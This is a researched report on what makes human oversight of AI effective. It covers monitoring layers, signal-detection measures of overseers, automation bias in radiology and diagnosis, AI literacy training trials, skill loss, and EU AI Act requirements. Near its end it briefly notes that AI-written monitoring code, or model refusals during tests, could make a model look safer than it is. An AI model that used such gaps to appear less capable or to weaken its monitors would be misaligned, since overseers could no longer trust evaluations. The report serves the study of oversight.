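# How staff skills, values, culture and team diversity affect the oversight of AI

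## What AI oversight in an organisation involves and how to tell whether it works

AI oversight is the deliberate human work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm. It ranges from a recruiter setting aside a single score that looks wrong to a group of executives deciding whether to sell a new model. Frontier developers, which train some of the most capable AI models in existence, rely on it, as do the far more numerous organisations that use AI to sort job applicants, assess loans, read scans or pay benefits. Overseers differ in what they know and what they care about. Their workplaces differ in how safely a junior employee can object, and their teams differ in their mix of backgrounds and professions. How much each difference matters for catching failures is an empirical question, and answering it requires a clear idea of what overseers do and what counts as doing it well.

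European law already treats some of these factors as important. The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that deploy such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two start dates for the high-risk rules. They apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

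An organisation can appoint an overseer and still fail to catch AI errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), a psychology paper, points out that current legislation defines neither the criteria for adequate supervision nor the competencies overseers need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly criticises governance frameworks, which list what overseers must be able to do but contain little on whether a person can realistically do it at each decision point.

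### Monitoring, intervention and the three layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of what AI oversight involves. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that somebody has to assign, train people for and give a place in the organisation. Oversight consists of monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means observing a system's behaviour and outputs and comparing them with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervention means responding to a risk found through monitoring, which can range from correcting one output to halting the process or retraining the system. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

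Gaube and colleagues divide AI oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight means dealing with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight means examining behaviour over many cases and changing the system or how people use it. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual obligations.

One of the paper's examples, a hiring system, involves all three layers of oversight. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio is known to cause transcription errors, which are worse when the applicant's first language is not English and can lower the score. In the real-time layer, a hiring manager has a warning tool that tracks audio quality and the rate of mistranscribed words. If it shows a problem with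 one applicant, the manager can ignore the score and judge the interview independently. The manager cannot easily tell whether the problem is isolated, but a technician in the systemic layer can, because they monitor a dashboard of benchmarks and fairness measures and would notice ratings drifting for a whole subgroup. The technician can warn the others or stop the scoring module. Compliance officers then decide whether the pattern is unfair and propose a fix. They can also stop the module.

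Oversight by these people can fail in many ways. A hiring manager with many applicants and little time for each may not notice the fault. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles, they found a risk that neither of two formally designated overseers would take responsibility.

Their framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar, and the co-authors wrote the worked cases themselves, covering hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The cases are good evidence that the framework helps people describe oversight, but not yet that organisations using it catch more failures. None of them covers a frontier developer's decision to release a model, though the framework's division of oversight applies there fairly naturally, with some staff checking a model's individual actions, others tracking its test results across versions, and others holding the company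 to its legal duties. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents interact, which makes the guardrails that developers set up in advance more important.

### What an effective overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a person in any of these layers can oversee AI effectively. It takes risk mitigation as the main aim of oversight and derives four conditions for effectiveness from that aim.

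The overseer needs *causal power*, a real ability to change the system or its effects. For a factory robot that may require a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, the ability to disregard the ranking may be enough. A stop button that does not work, or an objection that everyone ignores by default, gives only the appearance of power. The overseer also needs *epistemic access*, which is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. *Self-control* is the capacity to choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, the overseer needs *fitting intentions*, a genuine wish to reduce the risk with due regard for everyone it affects. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist supervisor of an admissions system who meets the first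 three conditions but uses them to do harm, overriding the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold to a degree that suits the context. The first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an employee who lacks the power or the knowledge to prevent a failure is not morally responsible for it, even if their job description makes them responsible.

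The conditions can be used to sort the factors that might improve oversight. Skills mainly affect epistemic access. For example, a physician who knows a disease well is better placed to notice a wrong diagnosis. Sterz and colleagues argue that domain expertise also adds some causal power, and that training can in principle support all four conditions, for instance by teaching people to recognise when their attention is slipping. They base these links on argument and earlier psychological research, and don't estimate the size of any effect.

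Values affect what employees intend to do, but so does their employer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and, according to the EDPS, had enough understanding and authority to override them. Many processed the notices without proper review because targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Good personal values may have little effect against an employer's priorities, and a European experiment with hiring and lending professionals has tested this possibility.

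Workplace culture matters most for whether overseers can use their power to intervene and whether they stay attentive. In Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on overrides. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. If overseers have to clash with their manager to intervene, their power is only formal. Heavy workloads also weaken self-control, since tired or hurried people check less.

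Team diversity does not fit neatly into any of the four conditions, because Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness for an individual. Diversity can change the range of things a group notices. If two people each spot 40 of 50 faults, together they find all 50 if they miss different ones, but only 40 if they miss the same ones. The members also have to tell each other what they see. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023), a paper on clinical teams in England and Wales, describes how differences in authority can stop junior staff from sharing opinions, and even facts, that bear on a senior colleague's decision. A diverse team with this kind of hierarchy may therefore fail to report much of what it notices.

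### Measuring whether overseers catch failures

Researchers can measure how well people notice faults. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The theory separates two qualities that people conflate when they talk about "good checkers": sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and response bias, which is how readily they raise a flag given the same evidence. Response bias depends on where the person sets their threshold, or *criterion*.

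Two rates are needed. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs an overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs flagged by mistake. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent gives 0, 80 per cent gives 0.84, and 10 per cent gives −1.28.

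In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 50 are faulty, and two overseers each catch 40 of them. The table also includes a third person, who flags 80 per cent of all outputs at random.

| | Faulty outputs caught (of 50) | Sound outputs wrongly flagged (of 950) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 40 | 95 | 80% | 10% | about 2.12 |
| Overseer B | 40 | 380 | 80% | 40% | about 1.09 |
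| Random flagging | 40 | 760 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Counting only the failures caught hides how often each person's flags are wrong. All three catch the same number, but about three in ten of A's flags point to a real fault, against fewer than one in ten of B's, so whoever follows up B's flags will mostly be wasting their time. Plain accuracy is also misleading, because a person who never flags anything judges 950 of 1,000 outputs correctly, while A judges only 895 correctly.

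Suppose A becomes more suspicious but no more perceptive. A might then catch 45 of the faults and wrongly flag 190 sound outputs. The hit rate has risen from 80 to 90 per cent, but the false-alarm rate has doubled to 20 per cent and d' is still 2.12, because only the criterion has changed. A study that reports only hits therefore cannot show that people have got better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends that tests include true but surprising statements alongside the errors, since scoring only hits rewards suspicion.

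A lower threshold can still be the right choice. Missing a breast cancer does far more harm than taking a second look at a healthy scan, whereas a bank that blocks too many legitimate payments loses customers. An organisation therefore has to judge for itself which mistakes are worse, since d' does not measure this.

The measure has limits. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of visual perception, explains that the simple formula assumes the evidence for faulty and for sound outputs follows two bell curves of equal width. With only a few faults in a test, someone may catch all of them, and the z of 100 per cent is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of faults, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90 per cent. The false-alarm rate is corrected in the same way. A harder problem is that somebody must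 know which outputs are faulty. Langer and colleagues extend the method from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, but the organisation must first choose a standard of fairness. In the hiring example, a score could pass one standard and fail another, so the manager's hit rate would depend on which standard the organisation chose.

Signal detection also helps clarify *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, names this bias and says that overseers must be able to remain aware of it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. Sterz and colleagues note that reliable systems make the problem worse, because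 it is reasonable to direct attention elsewhere when a machine is nearly always right.

The bias can depend on the direction of the AI's error, however. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a preregistered experiment published in 2026, education experts reviewed student work that carried a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22 per cent further from the objective rating under the AI label. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The bias can also be present when overall performance is equal. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that a system that recommends an answer shifts the user's threshold for what counts as enough evidence, while one that helps the user weigh hypotheses leaves the threshold about where it was without AI. Such causes lie in the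 design of the tool and the setting, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on the companies that supply AI does not deal with them adequately. Warning staff about the bias may be the cheapest remedy, but it does not change the tool's interface or their workload.

### Which evidence deserves most weight

The best evidence on what makes overseers catch more failures comes from experiments that count the failures caught. Researchers plant the faults, so they know the right answers and can work out both rates. If they also assign people at random to, say, training or no training, they can attribute a difference in results to the training. These experiments are less realistic than everyday work, because participants know they are in a study, the task is often short, and faults may turn up far more often than on a normal working day.

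Outcomes in the field are the next best evidence of whether oversight works. They come from decisions with real stakes, but nobody has a complete list of the failures, and an organisation that trains its staff well probably does other things well too, so good outcomes may not be due to the training. Proxy measures can also mislead. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, according to the EDPS. That could reflect blind trust, but it could equally reflect careful officers and a system that is right 95 per cent of the time.

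Airport security partly gets around this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into screeners' X-ray images at unpredictable moments and records which ones they spot. This gives an employer a hit rate from ordinary shifts. A field study that plants cases like these, or that assigns whole teams at random, can provide stronger evidence than a laboratory task.

Staff surveys and interviews are weaker evidence of how well people detect AI errors, though they are often the best evidence available on motives and fears. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each. Many tried to check every answer and said this was ineffective and frustrating. Designers should take these complaints seriously, but they don't show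 how many errors the participants caught, and people who feel confident may miss just as many.

Written commitments rank last as evidence that oversight works. A policy that promises trained overseers or protection for those who object records what an organisation has committed to, and outsiders can hold it to that. The Polish advisers also had a written right to override the algorithm. The scores that outside groups give frontier developers' safety frameworks are largely evidence of this kind.

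## What overseers need to know, what training achieves and how skill is lost

An overseer needs several kinds of competence to have what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and people often have one without the others. A radiologist may know breast cancer well but nothing about machine learning, a data scientist may understand the model but be unable to read a scan, and neither may ever have practised finding faults in AI output. Training courses tend to group these competences under "AI literacy", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines roughly as the ability to use AI tools effectively and to good purpose. This broad label obscures the fact that each gap in an overseer's competence lets through different failures.

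### What task knowledge, AI knowledge and practice each reveal

Task knowledge lets an overseer work out their own answer and compare it with the machine's. How much this helps depends on how easily they can check the output. In colonoscopy, for example, AI can mark a possible growth on the screen, and the doctor only has to look at that spot. A written diagnosis is harder to check because doing so takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, suggests this as one reason why physicians using the language model GPT-4 scored lower in a trial than GPT-4 alone. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have been unable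 to tell when to accept its advice, though the trial did not test this explanation. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), reports more generally that people are more likely to defer to an output when it is harder to verify.

Knowledge of how AI fails matters most when each output looks reasonable on its own. Sánchez describes an audit of an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using the records of 49,618 people. Its developers had trained it to predict healthcare spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Even a skilled doctor would have had little chance of noticing this from one patient's score. Someone who knew to check what the algorithm was trained to predict could have found the fault before anyone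 used it. In the auditors' simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Overseers sometimes need statistical knowledge. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge the overall rates. Catching such failures is the job of the systemic layer of oversight, where overseers need to know how to test a system over many cases. Gaube and colleagues divide the work similarly, assigning benchmarks to developers and the evaluation of outputs in context to experts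 in the field.

Overseers of single outputs also benefit from knowing where a system is weak, because they can then judge when to pay attention. The EDPS gives an example from 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky and crashed, killing a person. The system's training data contained few examples of such lighting. A driver who knew that could have watched the road more closely in strong sun. The EDPS adds that, besides this awareness, systems need safeguards that stop them from operating in conditions they cannot handle.

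Practice in detecting failures is different from both kinds of knowledge. Through practice, overseers can learn what an AI's mistakes look like and how often they miss one, but only if somebody tells them afterwards which of their judgements were right. Often nobody does. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. The tutors knew the subject, and each had to review at least five conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour, but the lecturer used their comments to update the model only once. They found the work repetitive and doubted that their interventions mattered. They liked a redesigned interface that let them pick out conversations and share findings with each other, but they still doubted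 that their interventions made a difference.

Faas and colleagues did not count the errors that the tutors caught, so we cannot tell whether the tutors improved. Still, the study shows how someone can do months of oversight and learn little about what share of errors they catch. Planted faults, like the fictional threats inserted into airport X-ray images, would give overseers that feedback.

### Experts resist wrong advice better, but not completely

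*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the experiment that the EDPS cites, examined whether expertise protects against automation bias. It sorted the 27 radiologists into three levels of experience. Each assigned the mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

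*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study in which nine readers, again at three levels of experience, looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with AI and once without, a comparison that Dratsch and colleagues did not make. In some cases the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Readers who still rated such a scan as unremarkable had caught the AI's mistake.

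| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | The same scans, with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both studies, the most experienced readers were the least misled by wrong AI advice. They were hardly better than beginners when the AI was right, or when they read the brain scans without it, so a test of ordinary performance would not have revealed the difference. Experience protected readers less fully in the mammogram study. The very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI was wrong, whereas the AI's false findings had no visible effect on the very experienced readers of brain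 scans. But each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings, so a modest effect on the experts could easily have gone unnoticed.

Dratsch and colleagues' figures probably overstate the problem. Their radiologists always saw an AI suggestion, so the drop in accuracy from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent is the difference between working with correct and incorrect suggestions, and the correct ones may have raised the first figure. Sánchez points out that the AI made 12 errors in 40 suggestions, far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that experienced radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but it's a poor guide to how many cancers they would miss at work.

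*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI that explains its outputs, gives another reason for caution about laboratory results. It found that five of the studies reporting automation bias had recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when professionals did a task from their own job. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, so some of what looks like misplaced trust in AI may arise because they have no reason to check its answers.

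Experience may offer less protection when the AI misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten professional readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast screening cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Experts can inspect and reject a false mark, but they have no reason to look twice when a mark is missing. The study was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. An employer that tests its overseers only with false alarms could overlook a serious weakness in their ability to spot what the AI misses.

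Overseers may also recognise an error but fail to act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation in which radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, categorised breast images and then recommended what to do next. Some of the AI's risk estimates were wrong. In 19.4 per cent of the cases that residents had categorised correctly, they changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but made the right recommendation in only 4.3 per cent. A test of categorisation alone would have counted these residents as catching the AI's errors, even when those errors changed their recommendations.

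Some of this deference has little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. The education experts described earlier did defer more to scores labelled as coming from an AI, but only when those scores were too harsh. Better knowledge of AI would not necessarily help a physician who defers to any confident second opinion.

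### Whether a little AI knowledge makes reliance worse

A common worry is that a short course could do harm by teaching people enough to trust AI but too little to doubt it. The main evidence for this comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

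Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, experience and general familiarity into an index of AI background. People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence.

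To test for a rise followed by a fall, they used a regression in which the log-odds of switching depend on background B through two terms:

1.289B − 1.547B²

The first term raises reliance, and the second lowers it more strongly as B grows. The expression is largest at B = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. About three-quarters of the participants scored below 0.31, so on this curve, more AI background went with more switching for most people. But the raw switching rates peaked near the average score of about 0.22. The survey therefore can't reliably show how much knowledge counts as "a little". The upper end is particularly uncertain because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

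A bigger problem with reading the curve as a warning about AI courses is that switching measures reliance on both good and bad advice. The average participant got 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, so taking advice was often reasonable. Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among participants who scored below 60 per cent in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from around half to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. This suggests that AI knowledge helped people use advice well.

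In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured errors directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The analysis covered only advice from an AI, and only the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. After adjusting for other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the AI in 8.3 per cent of the trials in which it was wrong, and civilians in 18.2 per cent.

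The cadets knew more about AI (an average background score of 0.41 against 0.25), but that does not seem to explain their advantage. In the regression, cadets had about 60 per cent lower odds of following wrong advice, while AI background had no detectable effect. However, the regression assumes that the effect of background is linear, so it could not have detected one that rose and then fell.

Cadets also paid more attention than the matched civilians to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the AI or analyst had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they did not assign it at random. The cadets had also done much better during practice, answering 77 per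 cent correctly against the civilians' 52 per cent, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians.

The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the civilians did, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. This is only weak evidence that the cadets had become better at telling good advice from bad. Simple suspicion would have raised their rate, but the rate is a poor measure of distrust because it includes every decision not to switch when the AI was right, even one that came from confidence in the first answer.

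These studies don't justify withholding basic AI training. They provide reasonable evidence that a little knowledge increases reliance, but only weak evidence that it makes people miss more errors. Neither study taught people about AI and then measured what changed, so an employer choosing a course can't tell from them what effect it would have.

### What trials of training have measured

Trials of AI training often measure only what people know or believe about themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. They scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group (55.22 against 51.44), with the clearest gains in understanding data and AI concepts. They rated their ability to recognise AI persuasion only slightly higher than the control group rated theirs (5.53 against 5.42), a difference that could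 easily be chance. Because these are self-ratings, they don't show whether participants actually became better at recognising persuasion.

*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a more practical course in robotics and machine learning, and the difficulty of evaluating such a course. Trainees took knowledge quizzes and rated how capable they felt. Because of a scheduling mistake, only three of the 13 trainees in the first group took the final literacy test. After the second course, the organisers held a competition between its graduates and military intelligence specialists, which is closer to a test of performance. Quizzes and self-ratings are easy to administer and can show that a course taught its material, but an overseer could do well on both and still approve a faulty output.

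*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of the more informative trials, which involved 44 physicians in Pakistan. They had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers randomly gave half the physicians unaltered suggestions and the other half suggestions with serious errors in three cases.

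Physicians given unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given suggestions with errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points per case. The share of cases with a correct first-choice diagnosis also fell, from 90.5 to 76.1 per cent.

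The trial cannot show whether AI literacy training works, because every physician in it had taken the course. Without the training, their scores might have fallen by 30 points, or by the same 14. The trial does show that physicians were still vulnerable to errors after 20 hours of relevant training, when researchers planted errors in half of the cases. A hospital therefore could not treat a course certificate as proof that a doctor will catch a wrong suggestion.

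Medical students show a similar weakness. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so students noticed that it had changed their minds but did not reliably recognise whether the change was for the better. Those who had done worst without AI improved the most. An overseer with weak task knowledge may therefore benefit most from AI on average but be poorly placed to notice its errors.

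Help at the moment of decision may add to the benefits of prior training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, again with errors in three of the AI's suggestions. Half of the physicians saw a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. Beside each suggestion, they also saw a rating of its likely accuracy, shown as a traffic light and a number. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging those of three language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

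The comparison is fair because both groups had training and only the cues differed. However, physicians may have simply followed the traffic-light cues without getting better at finding faults. In that case, the gain would depend on the three models behind the cues and would disappear whenever those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT. The overall reasoning score also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more bad suggestions or accepted more good ones.

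To settle the question, a trial would need to randomly assign overseers to training or no training, plant known faults among sound outputs, report both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and repeat the test some months later. None of these training trials does all of that. Employers could produce some of this evidence themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes proposals for periodic staff tests and "reliance drills" that check whether people depend on AI too much. Until someone runs such a trial, the best-supported way for an organisation to get competent overseers is to choose people who are already good at the task, then measure how well they do when working with the AI.

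### How skill fades when AI does the work

Hiring experts solves the problem only as long as they keep their skills. Gaube and colleagues list taking over from a failing system as one thing human oversight can achieve, and overseers can do that only if they can still do the work themselves. When people use AI every day, those who already have a skill may lose it because they practise it less, and newcomers may never acquire it.

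The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Sánchez, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors there still did some procedures without AI. The study compared 795 procedures done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 in the three months after it. The same 19 experienced endoscopists performed them all. The share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

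The outcome matters to patients, and these were experienced doctors. But the study did not randomly assign centres to use AI, and patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the statistical adjustment missed. Something else may also have changed over those months. Three months is too short to show whether a loss would last, and Sánchez found no other direct evidence of this kind in the medical literature. The decline could reflect a change in habits, such as waiting for a prompt that never comes, more than a loss of the ability to recognise an adenoma. That difference may not matter much to patients, but it affects the remedy, because a reminder may correct a habit while restoring a lost ability takes practice.

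The finding also has to be weighed against the technology's benefits. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, computer assistance raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A hospital may reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return, provided the AI is nearly always available and the doctors can still find what it misses. Budzyń and colleagues measured performance with the AI switched off, so their study does not test the second condition. The British eye-tracking study does, and its results are not reassuring. However, the drop in performance there appeared as soon as readers had prompts, so it was not caused by a gradual loss of skill.

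The clearest experiment on newcomers is in programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. They randomly gave half an AI assistant, then quizzed everyone on the library without AI. The developers who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, against 67 per cent for those who had coded by hand, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The assistant group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance.

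How the developers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who repeatedly relied on it to debug their code had the lowest quiz scores, and those who handed over the whole task also did poorly. Those who asked it to explain concepts or asked follow-up questions about its code did much better. But the developers chose their own approach, so this last group may have scored higher because they were more curious or able. The study covered one short session with one library, followed immediately by the quiz, so it cannot show what months of work with AI would do. The assistant also only answered questions in a chat window, whereas current coding agents write and run whole programs, which leaves the developer even less to do by hand.

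This matters to AI companies because their engineers now mostly direct and review code that AI has written. Reviewers need to read code and spot what is wrong with it, and Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap in debugging. An experienced engineer at such a company, like the Polish endoscopists, may lose a skill through lack of use. A new recruit is more like the junior developers and may become a reviewer without ever learning to write the kind of code under review. Neither study was of people who build frontier models, so how far the results apply to them is a matter of judgement. But the risk is greater at AI companies than at most software companies, because the code may include the tests and monitoring tools meant to reveal faults in the next model.

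An engineer who no longer understands the code can ask an AI to explain it, but that makes the engineer's review less independent. Faas and colleagues note that a person can assess a system only if their judgement is at least partly independent of it. If the same model writes the code and explains it to the reviewer, one misunderstanding can affect both the code and the explanation.

Sánchez proposes that hospitals audit how well clinicians work without AI and track how often they disagree with it, but acknowledges that nobody has yet validated either as a measure of safety. A software company could similarly ask engineers now and then to find planted bugs, with and without assistance. These exercises take time from productive work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that people delegate to AI because it is convenient, so rules that force them to work without it go against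 their incentives. An organisation that wants to keep these skills therefore has to give people paid time to practise, because people with deadlines will probably neglect a general instruction to do so.

### What European rules demand of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets requirements on competence in several articles. In its 2024 wording, Article 4 requires organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have enough AI literacy for their work. This duty has applied since February 2025 and is not limited to high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy, and postponing the high-risk rules in the same package. Organisations should therefore check the amended Act before relying on the 2024 wording.

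Article 14 is more specific about what overseers of high-risk systems must be able to do. It requires suppliers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the "necessary competence".

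Together, Articles 14 and 26(2) cover knowledge of AI and of the task, at least in general terms. Neither sets a minimum rate for detecting faults or requires evidence that overseers can detect them. An employer could send its recruiters on a one-day course, record their attendance and believe that it had complied, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that this record would prove little. "Necessary competence" could also support a stricter reading that would fit the evidence better, under which an employer would have to show that its overseers catch planted errors in the system they actually use.

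The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets a more detailed standard for the most advanced general-purpose models. It is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to comply with the Act. The chapter's Appendix 3.4 requires teams that test models for systemic risks, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. The appendix lists indications of a suitable background, which are a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, the design of a recognised test for the risk, or three years of work in a directly relevant field.

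Qualified people also need resources, so the appendix requires developers to give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Teams must also have computing power, the results of earlier tests and enough time. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Teams also need engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that could make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

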